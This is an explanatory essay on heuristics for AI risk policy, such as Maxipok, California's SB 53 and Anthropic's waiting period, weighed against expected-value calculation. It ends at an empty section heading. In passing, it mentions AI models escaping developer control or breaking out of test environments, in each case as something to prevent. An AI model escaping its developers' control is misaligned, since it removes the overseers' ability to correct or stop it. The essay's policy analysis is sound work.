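# Rules of thumb for avoiding AI catastrophe and securing large benefits: how to write them and how to tell whether they change outcomes

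## What these rules are and why people use them

A rule of thumb, or heuristic, is a short instruction that people follow using little information and without working out the full consequences each time. Philosophers, AI companies and legislators have proposed such rules for advanced artificial intelligence, some to make a catastrophe less likely and some to make very large benefits more likely.

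Under Maxipok, a rule from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, anyone acting for the good of the world at large should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* restates the rule in order to dispute it. California's SB 53, a law of September 2025, places duties on the developer of any AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic promised, as an experiment, to keep each model that advances the frontier of capabilities out of research on more capable successors for 14 days after its training. Häggström (2026) quotes the promise in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and dismisses it as inadequate.

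Maxipok sets an aim but doesn't specify an action. The Californian threshold is a number that a developer can calculate before training begins, though it is only loosely connected to danger. Anthropic's waiting period specifies an action and a length of time. All three reduce what people have to estimate, because nobody has to predict the future of humanity to apply the threshold or the waiting period, and Maxipok replaces a sum over every possible future with a single probability.

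### The calculation that the rules replace

That sum is the expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a good future with AI is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth 0, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The expected value is 0.90 × 100, or 90. Now suppose a delay would reduce the value of the good future to 99 but remove a fifth of the risk, lowering it to 8%. The expected value rises to 0.92 × 99, or about 91.1, so the delay is worthwhile. If the risk starts at 2%, the same delay lowers it by a fifth to 1.6%, but the expected value falls from 98 to about 97.4. Whether the delay is worthwhile therefore depends on the starting risk.

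Both starting points are close to what informed people believe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The estimate was 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Other groups give quite different figures for a related risk, human extinction or permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high estimates. In February 2026, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* collected answers from 59 people before a meeting on existential risk. The median was 25% and answers ranged from 5% to 95%, although the organisers warned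 that people who work on the problem have mostly already decided that it is serious.

Discussion has done little to close these gaps. A forecasting tournament brought specialists together with superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, and offered prizes for accuracy in the hope that their forecasts would converge. *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they did not. One commenter on the 2026 survey calculated that participants' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, even after leaving out seven people who answered zero.

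Some of the disagreement may be only apparent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts give no timeframe, that they mean different things by "doom", and that their figures depend heavily on how they assume institutions will respond. This last point makes it harder to evaluate a rule. An expert who says 10% may already be assuming that governments will adopt sensible rules, including the one being evaluated. If so, the 10% already includes that rule's effect, and subtracting the effect would count it twice.

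There are no past catastrophes of this kind to help settle the disagreement, as past claims would help an insurer. Bostrom observed in *Existential Risks* that people have long experience of personal, local and endurable global hazards, but that threats to humanity's whole future are a recent category with features that make ordinary risk management ineffective. We also can't test a rule by comparing survival rates between civilisations that adopted it and civilisations that didn't.

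The effects of a rule also depend on how other people respond to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He reports that after a few such conversations, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works better for the leading company and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's conduct induces rivals both to copy its safety practices and to race towards superintelligence, and that this is a poor bargain if the practices are inadequate. Amodei's recollections of recruitment are some reason to believe that practices spread, but they give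 no way to weigh that gain against the extra speed.

Policymakers cannot wait for these questions to be settled. *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench a policy that does not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they act late. California's SB 53 is partly meant to address this dilemma by making companies disclose more, so that later policies can be based on better evidence. New York and Illinois have already built similar frameworks, before the release of any of the annual safety-incident reports that SB 53 requires from January 2027. Simple rules can spread this quickly because they are easy to understand and copy, even if no one yet knows what effect they have.

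### Existential catastrophe and eucatastrophe

To ask whether a rule changes the chance of catastrophe, we have to define catastrophe. The obvious definition, human extinction, is easy to understand but too narrow, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) explain in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the earth, prevents all rebellion through mass surveillance and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last people die. Most of the damage happens when the regime takes hold, even though the eruption causes the extinction.

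Bostrom's own definition covers this case, because it includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential as well as premature extinction. But if the regime leaves people a slight chance of escape and they eventually get out, the loss was not permanent. By this definition, the takeover was then never an existential catastrophe, even though everyone alive at the time had the strongest reasons to prevent it.

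Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys most of the expected value of humanity's future, by extinction or by a lasting bad condition. The threshold for "most" is a matter of choice; Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests 90% but would accept 50%. In her version of the regime example, people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing a dictatorship. If the future had an expected value of 100 before the takeover, life under a permanent dictatorship has a value of 0, and an overthrow would restore the full 100, then the takeover cuts expected value to 1.

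If people do overthrow the regime, expected value rises from 1 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, an event after which the expected value of the future is much higher than before. (J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.) Entering the regime still counts as a catastrophe, given the chances at the time. If the regime instead closes the last way out, expected value drops from 1 to 0 and humanity has suffered a second existential catastrophe. This is slightly odd, since the second loss is a ninety-ninth of the size of the first, but it follows from measuring each loss against what was left.

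Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the origin of life as an example of a probable past eucatastrophe. Greaves lists the settlement of space and "friendly" advanced AI among possible future ones, but leaves open how much people can do to bring such events about.

As a refinement, Greaves prefers to consider what an event would cause and set aside what it merely reveals. If people live under a dictatorship they reasonably hope to overthrow, and then discover that AI secretly made it permanent some time ago, their estimate of how good the future will be falls sharply. But the loss happened when the dictatorship became permanent, before anyone discovered it. The same distinction matters for judging rules. If a company suddenly adopts a strict safety rule, outsiders may sensibly conclude that it has found something alarming and raise their estimate of the danger, but the rule has not made the world more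 dangerous.

Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Greaves's other examples include a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. A disaster can also be enormous without being existential. An event that killed a tenth of humanity would be the worst in recorded history, but the survivors might still recover and have a long future. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković use "global catastrophic risk" loosely to mean a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale, and *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* warns against treating the term as equivalent to "existential risk". A permanent dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe even if few people died when it took power.

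Laws usually set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, but only a 1% to 5% chance, depending on how fast AI progresses, that an AI catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity by then. A rule could prevent many of the smaller events without making the larger ones less likely. For example, it might stop careless criminals but do nothing about a model that its developer cannot control.

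### What it means for a rule to work

Someone who says that a rule "works" may mean that people followed it, that behaviour changed, or that the chance of the outcome changed. Each of these can be true without the next one being true.

A company can comply with California's SB 53 without changing its behaviour. The law requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. But the legislature's own findings record that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, though their reporting was uneven, so some may only be publishing what they would have published anyway. Another company may test its models more thoroughly because of the law, but the chance of catastrophe could still stay the same if the tests miss the dangerous capability or the danger comes from a developer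 outside California's reach.

People can follow a waiting period and change their behaviour without necessarily making a catastrophe less likely. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Full compliance with a 14-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days, because researchers kept using the best AI model already in use, which was only slightly behind the new one. Researchers did change their behaviour, since they used an older model for two weeks. But whether the delay makes a catastrophe less likely depends on what people do with the 37 days, which can't be determined from a model of timing. With Maxipok, even compliance is hard to judge, because two people can both sincerely try to maximise the probability of avoiding catastrophe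 while doing opposite things.

A rule may also change the behaviour of people it does not bind, as Amodei believes Anthropic's practices do. Anyone who assesses only the company that adopted the rule would miss that effect, and would also miss a rival speeding up in response.

To find out whether a rule changed the chance of an outcome, one has to compare it with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the rule. The counterfactual includes what people would have done instead, because people without a particular rule rarely do nothing. They fall back on habit, an older rule or somebody else's rule. Amodei makes this kind of comparison for his whole company when he writes that it could reduce the risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

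Comparing outcomes with and without a rule measures its effect, but a rule can have a good effect and still be a poor choice. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% without a rule, 9% with the rule that people adopted, and 8% with another rule that they could have adopted just as easily. The adopted rule lowered the risk by one percentage point, but the other would have lowered it by two. To judge a rule, we therefore need to compare outcomes under it with outcomes under the best rule that the same people could realistically have adopted. This comparison covers large benefits as well as catastrophes, so if a rule makes both less likely, the lost benefits count against it.

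Some of the sharpest disputes about current rules are about the word "realistically". In his essay, Amodei proposed that the law impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic voluntarily committed to only 14. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes both but would prefer a longer period. He thinks the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. If he is right that it is infeasible, a pause is not a fair standard for judging the 14 days, but if Lifland is right, 14 days is very little by comparison. It is harder to tell whether a 60-day wait is a fair standard, because a legislature could impose it on every company at once, while a single company would have to bear the burden alone.

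Evidence can partly settle what people could realistically have done. New York and Illinois followed California in passing a disclosure law within about a year, which is a good reason to think other state legislatures could have passed one too. There is no comparable precedent for a pause by all the leading companies. This makes it harder to show that a pause was possible, but does not prove that it was impossible.

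## Deciding whether a simple rule is better than a calculation

Instead of following a rule, a developer or regulator could calculate the expected value of each option every time and choose the highest. This often does worse than following the rule, even though a calculation can use everything the rule uses and more, and even when it takes no time or money.

### Why ignoring information can help

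Suppose an analyst predicts a quantity from a sample of past cases. A different sample would have led to a different prediction. The bias of the analyst's method is the difference between the truth and the average prediction over many possible samples. Its variance is the average squared distance between the individual predictions and that average. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, use the standard formula that combines the two:

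expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Noise is error that no method can remove, such as faulty measurement. It affects every method equally, so we can ignore it when comparing them.

A simple rule with a bias of 3 and a variance of 4 has an expected squared error of 3² + 4, or 13. A detailed model with a bias of 1 and a variance of 25 has an expected squared error of 1² + 25, or 26. The model's predictions would be closer to the truth if they were averaged over many samples. But the analyst has only one sample, and the model's predictions vary so much from sample to sample that its expected squared error is twice the rule's.

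More data would change the result, because variance usually falls roughly in inverse proportion to sample size while bias stays the same. With a little over two and a half times as much data, the rule and the model would both score about 10.5. With more data than that, the model would do better.

Aikman and colleagues borrow an illustration from *Homo Heuristicus* by Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009). It represents London's temperatures over the year 2000 as a smooth curve, which is a polynomial of degree 3, and takes 30 noisy readings from it. Polynomials of higher degree can have more bends. A polynomial of high degree fits the 30 readings best, but one of degree 3 best predicts the whole curve. One of degree 2 is too simple to match the curve, but it still predicts better than one of degree 10, which bends to follow the noise.

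Even a correct model can forecast worse than a simpler one. In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) of the Bank of England simulated daily movements in a share price and forecast their volatility with several models, including the one that had generated the data. With less than about two years of data, a simpler model forecast better than the true one. Estimates of the true model forecast better than a much simpler one only after more than 100,000 days of data, or about 400 years.

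Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists study what they call fast-and-frugal heuristics, which use a few pieces of information and ignore the rest. One of these helps doctors decide whether a patient with suspected heart disease needs intensive care. If one segment of the electrocardiogram is raised, the patient goes straight to intensive care. If it is not, and chest pain is not the main symptom, the patient gets an ordinary bed. Otherwise the doctors check a short list of other symptoms and send the patient to intensive care if any one is present. According to Aikman and colleagues, doctors can sort patients more accurately with these three questions than with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the available information.

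According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, a rule's success depends on how well it suits its environment, so simple rules don't always do better. Researchers have to establish how well a rule fits for each kind of problem.

### Evidence from investments and banks

To choose an investment portfolio by calculation, an investor estimates the average return on each asset and how the returns move together, then works out the best balance of return and risk. The simple alternative, 1/N, puts an equal share into each of N assets. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 optimising models against 1/N on seven sets of data. None was consistently better on return per unit of risk, the value of the return to a cautious investor, or the amount of trading. They calculated that optimising would need more than 3,000 months of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and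 more than 6,000 with 50, while investors typically use 120. Harry Markowitz, who developed the optimising method, used 1/N for his own retirement savings. On Chinese stocks, however, optimised portfolios have done better than 1/N when there were many assets to choose from.

Banks provide a comparison with higher stakes. A bank's capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio does the same but counts an asset for less if regulators consider it safe. Haldane and Madouros examined about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the financial crisis that followed, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. Those 37 had started with leverage ratios that were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a statistically significant difference. Their risk-weighted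 ratios did not differ significantly.

Aikman and colleagues later studied 116 large banks, 42 of which failed. For each indicator, they found the cut-off that best separated failures from survivors. They then scored the indicator by subtracting the hit rate from the false-alarm rate and halving the result, so a perfect indicator scores −0.5 and a useless one 0. The leverage ratio scored −0.20 and the risk-weighted ratio −0.11. A cut-off at a leverage ratio of about 4.15% would have flagged 74% of the banks that failed and 35% of the survivors.

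This is good evidence that equal weights can compete with risk weights, but all the failures came from one crisis, and the researchers chose the cut-offs afterwards using the same banks. The risk-weighted ratios of 2006 also used only a few broad categories of risk, so the comparison did not test the much more complex models that banks have since used to calculate their own requirements.

The ranking also reversed when Haldane and Madouros examined 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed. Among these banks, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure but the leverage ratio did not. Yang's *Predicting bank failures* examined 417 failures and likewise found that the leverage ratio was better for large banks, while both ratios were important for smaller ones. Perhaps risk weights work well for small banks because those banks' risks are easier to measure, or perhaps American banks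 responded to an existing minimum leverage ratio by buying riskier assets.

Haldane and Madouros then varied the amount of data. A model with five indicators, fitted to 100 randomly chosen small banks, predicted failures among other banks worse than any one of its indicators did alone, and worse than assuming every bank had the average failure rate. When fitted to 1,000 banks, the model predicted failures better than the average rate did, but still worse than a single indicator of how much cash and other easily sold assets a bank held.

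Aikman and colleagues tested the more elaborate capital models in simulations using records of corporate defaults from 1920 to 2011. The model-based method estimated the chance of default from the previous five years and set capital so that losses should exceed it only once in 1,000 years, but losses exceeded it about ten times as often. After a few calm years, the estimates and the required capital fell, leaving the bank with too little capital for the next wave of defaults. Fixed weights did better, even when scaled to require the same capital on average. For the riskiest loans, however, the model led to fewer and smaller shortfalls but required two to three times as much capital. The researchers also tried setting minimums for the estimated chance of default, which prevented shortfalls on all but the riskiest loans.

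### Rules without a track record

Researchers could check the rules in all these comparisons against many past cases. Haldane and Madouros stress that good rules of thumb come from long experience, and they worry that most bank supervisors have not worked through a full crisis cycle of 20 to 30 years. Nobody has experience of an existential catastrophe caused by AI.

The lack of cases is a serious problem for calculation, because anyone modelling such a catastrophe has to rely on judgement, and the surveys described earlier found that informed people's judgements differ enormously. A detailed model with such uncertain inputs will have a very large variance. This favours simple rules, but it doesn't tell us which one to use. "Never train a model above a certain size" and "build as fast as possible" recommend opposite things, yet both have no variance, because neither depends on an estimate.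 To choose between them we need to know their biases, which researchers normally measure using past cases. If the simple rule in the earlier example had a bias of 10 instead of 3, it would score 104, four times as bad as the model's 26.

Saving effort is another common reason given for using rules of thumb. It is a good reason for everyday choices, but *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* gives reasons to doubt that it extends to institutions. A shopper may sensibly take the first acceptable apple, but someone buying an apple orchard should take more time to decide. Institutions can also do analysis that individuals can't, and evolution has not shaped their rules as it has shaped some human instincts. A government deciding how to regulate AI therefore needs a better reason for using a simple rule than saving effort.

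The choice also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Squared error treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, which is inappropriate if one leads to an unnecessary delay and the other to extinction. Aikman and colleagues built a decision tree from four bank indicators that caught 82% of the banks that failed but also flagged 50% of those that survived. The leverage ratio alone is better if the hit rate and the false-alarm rate count equally, but the tree is better if the hit rate counts for about twice as much. Someone choosing a rule for AI must similarly weigh missed catastrophes against lost benefits, using cost-benefit analysis.

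People already use untested rules of thumb to decide whether to take the danger from AI seriously. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, compiled a list of usually sound ones that count against taking it seriously. One is that people who predict doom from new technology have usually been wrong. Others are that the claim of danger is extreme, that nobody can test it by experiment, and that it doesn't match people's experience of existing systems. The list also includes the objections that nobody has a concrete account of how the disaster would happen and that it is too far off for anyone to do useful work on it now.

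Busy people need such rules because they hear many alarming claims, most of them false. But the rules are less reliable for an event that could happen only once. If an earlier prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to include it in the doomsayers' record. Requiring an experimental test of the whole disaster would rule out true warnings as well as false ones. Failing these tests is therefore only weak evidence that AI is safe, though this doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Krueger thought that researchers should not refuse to consider a well-made case from someone they respect, but was unsure whether they had any such duty if they had only seen a few headlines. That limit seems sensible, because the rules can help people decide what to read but not whether it is true.

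### Looking for options that work across many models

The main alternative is robust decision making, a method from RAND, an American research organisation. Analysts look for an option that does acceptably across many models of how the world might work, instead of the best option under a single set of probabilities.

The analysts start by building a model of the system and listing the options. They then use a computer to generate a wide range of plausible futures and work out how each option would perform in them. One common measure is regret, which is how much worse an option does than the best available option in the same future. The analysts use the results to design new options and add futures they had overlooked. They repeat the process until the improvements no longer justify the extra work.

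The planners of London's flood defences drew on methods of this kind for a project meant to last a century. Climate models could not reliably predict local conditions that far ahead. A wall that was too low would leave parts of central London open to flooding, and one that was too high would waste billions of pounds.

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose a regulator is considering a waiting period for new AI models and has three models of what might happen. The table gives the chance of catastrophe for each option.

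| | Rivals copy the wait | Rivals race ahead | Only a long wait helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Short wait | 8% | 11% | 20% |
| Long wait | 6% | 14% | 5% |

If the regulator considers only the first two models, the largest regret is 4 percentage points for no wait, 2 for a short wait and 4 for a long wait, so the short wait is the robust choice. An expected-value calculation would also favour it if the probability that rivals copy the wait were between a third and 60%, but the regulator would first have to estimate that probability. Adding the third model raises the largest regret to 15 points for both no wait and a short wait but leaves it at 4 for a long wait, which becomes the robust choice. People can use robust decision making without agreeing on probabilities, but they still have to agree on which models to consider.

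*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* classes this method as a heuristic too, because analysts deliberately ignore information that does not help them choose between the options. The method is slow and expensive, so it suits large decisions by institutions. A regulator could use it once to choose a rule, and developers could then follow the rule without repeating the analysis. Someone can consistently believe that the best action is the one with the highest expected value and that people will do better by following a rule than by calculating expected values themselves.

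### Does a rule solve the problem of cluelessness?

Both methods assume that analysts can roughly predict the results of each option in a given future. Some philosophers doubt that we can do this if we count effects on the distant future. In 2000, James Lenman argued that we are almost entirely ignorant of the consequences of our actions, and used this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that consequences determine whether an action is right.

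In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which affects which children some of them conceive, and those children affect the world in many ways. The good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel out. If there are 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will on average be about 80 units away from zero, far more than a single unit of good from helping her across.

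Greaves accepts that we can't know which action will turn out better. But we have no more reason to think that helping an old lady will lead to a distant disaster than that walking past will, so we should give the two possibilities equal probability. Their contributions to expected value then cancel out, leaving only the effects we can foresee.

Lenman objects that this kind of reasoning can produce contradictions. If we know only that a book's cover is a single colour, we might give red a probability of one half, because the cover is either red or not, or one tenth, because there are ten possible colours. Greaves thinks this is much less of a problem than Lenman supposes.

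Greaves is more concerned about complex cluelessness, where we have evidence pointing in different directions and don't know how to weigh it. Paying for bed nets protects people from malaria, but it also affects the size of the population, which could have good or bad effects later. Rules about AI raise the same difficulty. A waiting period might give researchers time to make a model safer, or let a less careful company take the lead, and there are reasons to expect both. We can't assume that these effects cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases, which would make cluelessness a problem in both.

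Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, argue that rules of thumb can help with everyday decisions. Getting up early might slightly change the course of history, but nobody can estimate such effects well enough to use them in deciding when to set an alarm, so it is reasonable to follow a rule that ignores them. However, Thorstad and Mogensen say that large decisions about the long-term future should be difficult, and that we would suspect that anyone who found them easy was oversimplifying. Rules meant to prevent an AI catastrophe involve such decisions, so this defence gives them little support.

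A rule can therefore end someone's indecision while leaving them clueless about the consequences of their actions. Someone who follows Maxipok still has to judge whether an action makes existential catastrophe more or less likely, and that judgement depends on all the conflicting evidence. A calculation would not help, because it needs the same evidence. Mogensen concludes in *Maximal Cluelessness* that we have no compelling decision theory that both fits a long-term perspective and takes the depth of our uncertainty seriously.

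But we can be more confident about the long-term effects of some actions than others. Thorstad and Mogensen think we can be reasonably certain that nuclear disarmament would improve the long-term future, but not that getting out of bed would. The case for a rule is stronger when people can explain how it would prevent a catastrophe and have reason to think its side effects would be smaller than that benefit.

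### When to choose a simple rule

A simple rule has an advantage when a calculation would require many estimates based on little data, especially if long calm periods can end in sudden, very large losses. The risk of an AI catastrophe fits this description well. But people also need some reason to think the rule reduces the risk. Since there are no past catastrophes to learn from, they have to examine the steps by which the rule is supposed to work. They can't observe whether a two-week wait prevents an existential catastrophe, but they can find out whether researchers use the time to look for dangerous faults and fix any they would otherwise have missed. Such observations can also improve forecasts of the rule's effect.

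The rule should work acceptably under each of the main views of what will happen. If it helps only when rivals copy it, its supporters need evidence that rivals will do so. If it would be disastrous under a view that many informed people hold, its simplicity is not a good enough reason to adopt it.

Simple rules are also useful when the people doing the calculation want a particular answer. Banks can reduce the capital they must hold by adjusting their own risk models, and Aikman and colleagues argue that regulators can detect this manipulation more easily when the rules are simple. An AI company estimating the danger of its own product has a similar incentive to reach a low figure. A rule can also save time in an emergency. If a model breaks out of a test environment, staff can follow a rule to shut it down immediately, whereas estimating the danger carefully might take hours.

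Calculation is more suitable when there are many relevant cases and conditions are stable. For example, a company adjusting a filter against common kinds of misuse can learn from many recorded requests. It can also combine a calculation with a simple rule, as in the bank simulations that used floors, by adjusting its precautions as evidence comes in but keeping a fixed minimum even after a long period without incidents.

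## Choosing what the rule should aim at: less catastrophe, more benefit or both

Anyone who writes a rule for AI has to decide which outcomes it should make more or less likely. A company that holds back a new model to look for faults gives up some benefit for safety, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much each matters. Maxipok is a simple rule that counts only existential catastrophes. Its critics also want to count the differences between good futures, and some people have proposed other aims to supplement or replace it.

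### Bostrom's rule

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that a utilitarian who adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, and judges gambles by their expected value, should prioritise reducing existential risk over speeding up technology. A civilisation spread across the galaxies could contain an enormous amount of wellbeing. Delaying technology would lose only a small share of it, whereas an existential catastrophe would lose almost all of it. Forethought quotes Bostrom as calling the reduction of existential risk the utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

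By 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom was offering Maxipok to anyone acting from impartial concern, utilitarian or not. A fairly good future and a magnificent one both count as "OK" under the rule. He called it "at best" a rule of thumb and limited it to the impartial good, which leaves out the special concern people have for themselves, their families and their contemporaries. His 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence starts instead from the interests of people already alive.

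### Existential impact and trajectory impact

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi think that Maxipok leaves out too much even for someone who is completely impartial. *Against Maxipok* summarises a longer paper that they published through the research group Forethought in January 2026. That paper includes a formula that separates what Maxipok counts from what it ignores.

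They compare each action, x, with a baseline, b, in which people waste the time or money they control. P_x is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe if people take the action, and P_b is that probability under the baseline. K_x is the expected value of the future if people take the action and no catastrophe happens, and K_b is the corresponding value under the baseline.

If a catastrophe counts as zero, the future has an expected value of P_x × K_x with the action and P_b × K_b without it. The difference between the two has two parts:

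gain from the action = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

MacAskill and Assadi call the first part the action's existential impact. It is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by what the future would have been worth anyway. The second part, the trajectory impact, is the change in how good the future would be if catastrophe is avoided, multiplied by the chance of avoiding it.

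Their main example is a choice about world government. In it, terrorists have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, and the chance of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero. But it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the world 5% less valuable at every later time.

If the future without a world government is worth 1, then P_b is 0.99, K_b is 1, P_x is 1 and K_x is 0.95. The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1, or +0.01. The trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. The total is −0.04, so forming the government makes the future worse in expectation. Someone following Maxipok would support it anyway, because it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 99% to 100%.

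With these figures, forming the government would be worthwhile only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%. If that risk were 10%, for example, forming the government would raise the expected value from 0.90 to 0.95.

Maxipok fails in this case because a loss of 5% is too small to count as a catastrophe. If the government destroyed 95% of the future's value, forming it would itself be an existential catastrophe, and a follower of Maxipok would oppose it. But a loss of 40% is below even the lower of the two thresholds Greaves considers acceptable, so the follower would still accept that loss to remove a 1% risk. These invented figures show that Maxipok can go badly wrong, but not how often it does.

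MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives a reason to think that trajectory impact could matter more than existential impact. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century without a catastrophe, but a typical surviving future achieves only 10% of the value of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add an expected 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%), which is 36 times as much. Even raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk entirely.

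The ratio is very sensitive to the estimates. If the chance of survival is 95% and surviving futures achieve 5% of what is possible, the ratio rises to 361. MacAskill adds that a world only just saved from extinction is probably badly coordinated or poorly run, so its future may be worse than average. This makes saving it somewhat less valuable than the calculation suggests.

However, nobody can make every surviving future perfect. A problem can be large even if another year of work on it would achieve little, and people may know much more about preventing a pandemic than about improving the values of a civilisation thousands of years from now. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, and it is why he gives the two kinds of work comparable priority instead of ranking the improvement of good futures first.

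### Are futures either near-best or near-worthless?

In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Assadi argue against Maxipok by first restating it as a claim that could be true or false. The claim is that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might need to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible reduction in existential risk.

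This would be true if almost all futures were either very good or nearly worthless. Bostrom writes that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall sharply into two such groups, and less useful when they vary continuously. MacAskill and Assadi call the idea of two groups Dichotomy, which they define as the claim that the difference humanity and its successors make to the value of the universe will almost certainly be close to zero or close to some particular high value, and that no action can move it outside those two clusters.

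Dichotomy supports Maxipok only if people can appreciably change the chance of catastrophe and the good futures are very similar in value. Under the formula, an action that is certain to make good futures 1% better is worth about as much as one that reduces the risk by one percentage point. So if people can reduce the risk by at most one point, Maxipok is safe to follow only if they can't make good futures even 1% better or worse. If they can reduce the risk by only a tenth of a point, that limit falls to about 0.1%.

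#### Good civilisations might converge

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity, which pulls in any object that comes close enough to a planet. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%.

They reply that an immortal dictator might take control of the world. The dictator could learn what is morally valuable and not care, or avoid hearing any argument that might change the regime's goals. Depending on what the dictator wanted, the future could have almost any value.

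A more detailed argument for convergence relies on people becoming extremely rich. Suppose a person's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on doing good. Each extra unit of x adds less satisfaction than the last, while each extra unit of y adds about the same. Beyond some level of wealth, even someone with a weak wish to do good would spend almost all additional money on it.

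But the Forethought paper points out that some selfish desires don't fade with wealth. A person might want to live as long as possible or collect galaxies. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, their combined demand for wealth has no limit. People who spend their fortunes on moral causes may also be mistaken about morality, and might, for example, fill the galaxies with temples to their god.

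One commenter thought that people who want to do whatever is right would share their evidence and come to similar conclusions. This is plausible for those people, but not for someone who simply wants the temples. Even people who came to similar conclusions could be wrong.

#### Value might have an upper limit

Many people think that a hundred billion free and happy people living in peace would be about as good as a future could be. Few would give that up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. We can represent this view by adding up everyone's wellbeing and then applying a function that levels off. If we use tanh, a total wellbeing of 2 has a value of about 0.96 and a total of 3 about 0.995, so 50% more wellbeing makes the future only about 3% better. If most surviving civilisations reached a total of at least 2, their futures would be nearly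 equal in value.

The limit would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, but high enough that the world isn't already close to it. If the world were already close, people would have little reason to protect the distant future. Another difficulty is that the value of an action today would depend on how much wellbeing already existed elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations. If that amount were very large, human actions could change the total only slightly. Over such a small range the curve is almost straight, so someone who held this view would act much like someone who thought value had no limit.

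The limit also seems to apply only to good things. Extreme suffering seems about ten times worse with ten times as many victims. There are roughly 10^22 star systems within reach. If happiness in one solar system is close to the upper limit but suffering keeps adding up, the worst possible future is more than 10^22 times as bad as the best is good. A probability only slightly above one in 10^22 of that worst future would make human survival bad in expectation, and a person with this view might favour extinction. The commenter who expected people to reach similar moral conclusions objected that vast suffering is unlikely, because future people would end their lives if those lives were not worth living. But to answer this argument, the probability would have to be around one in 10^22 or lower.

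#### The best things might be far better than everything else

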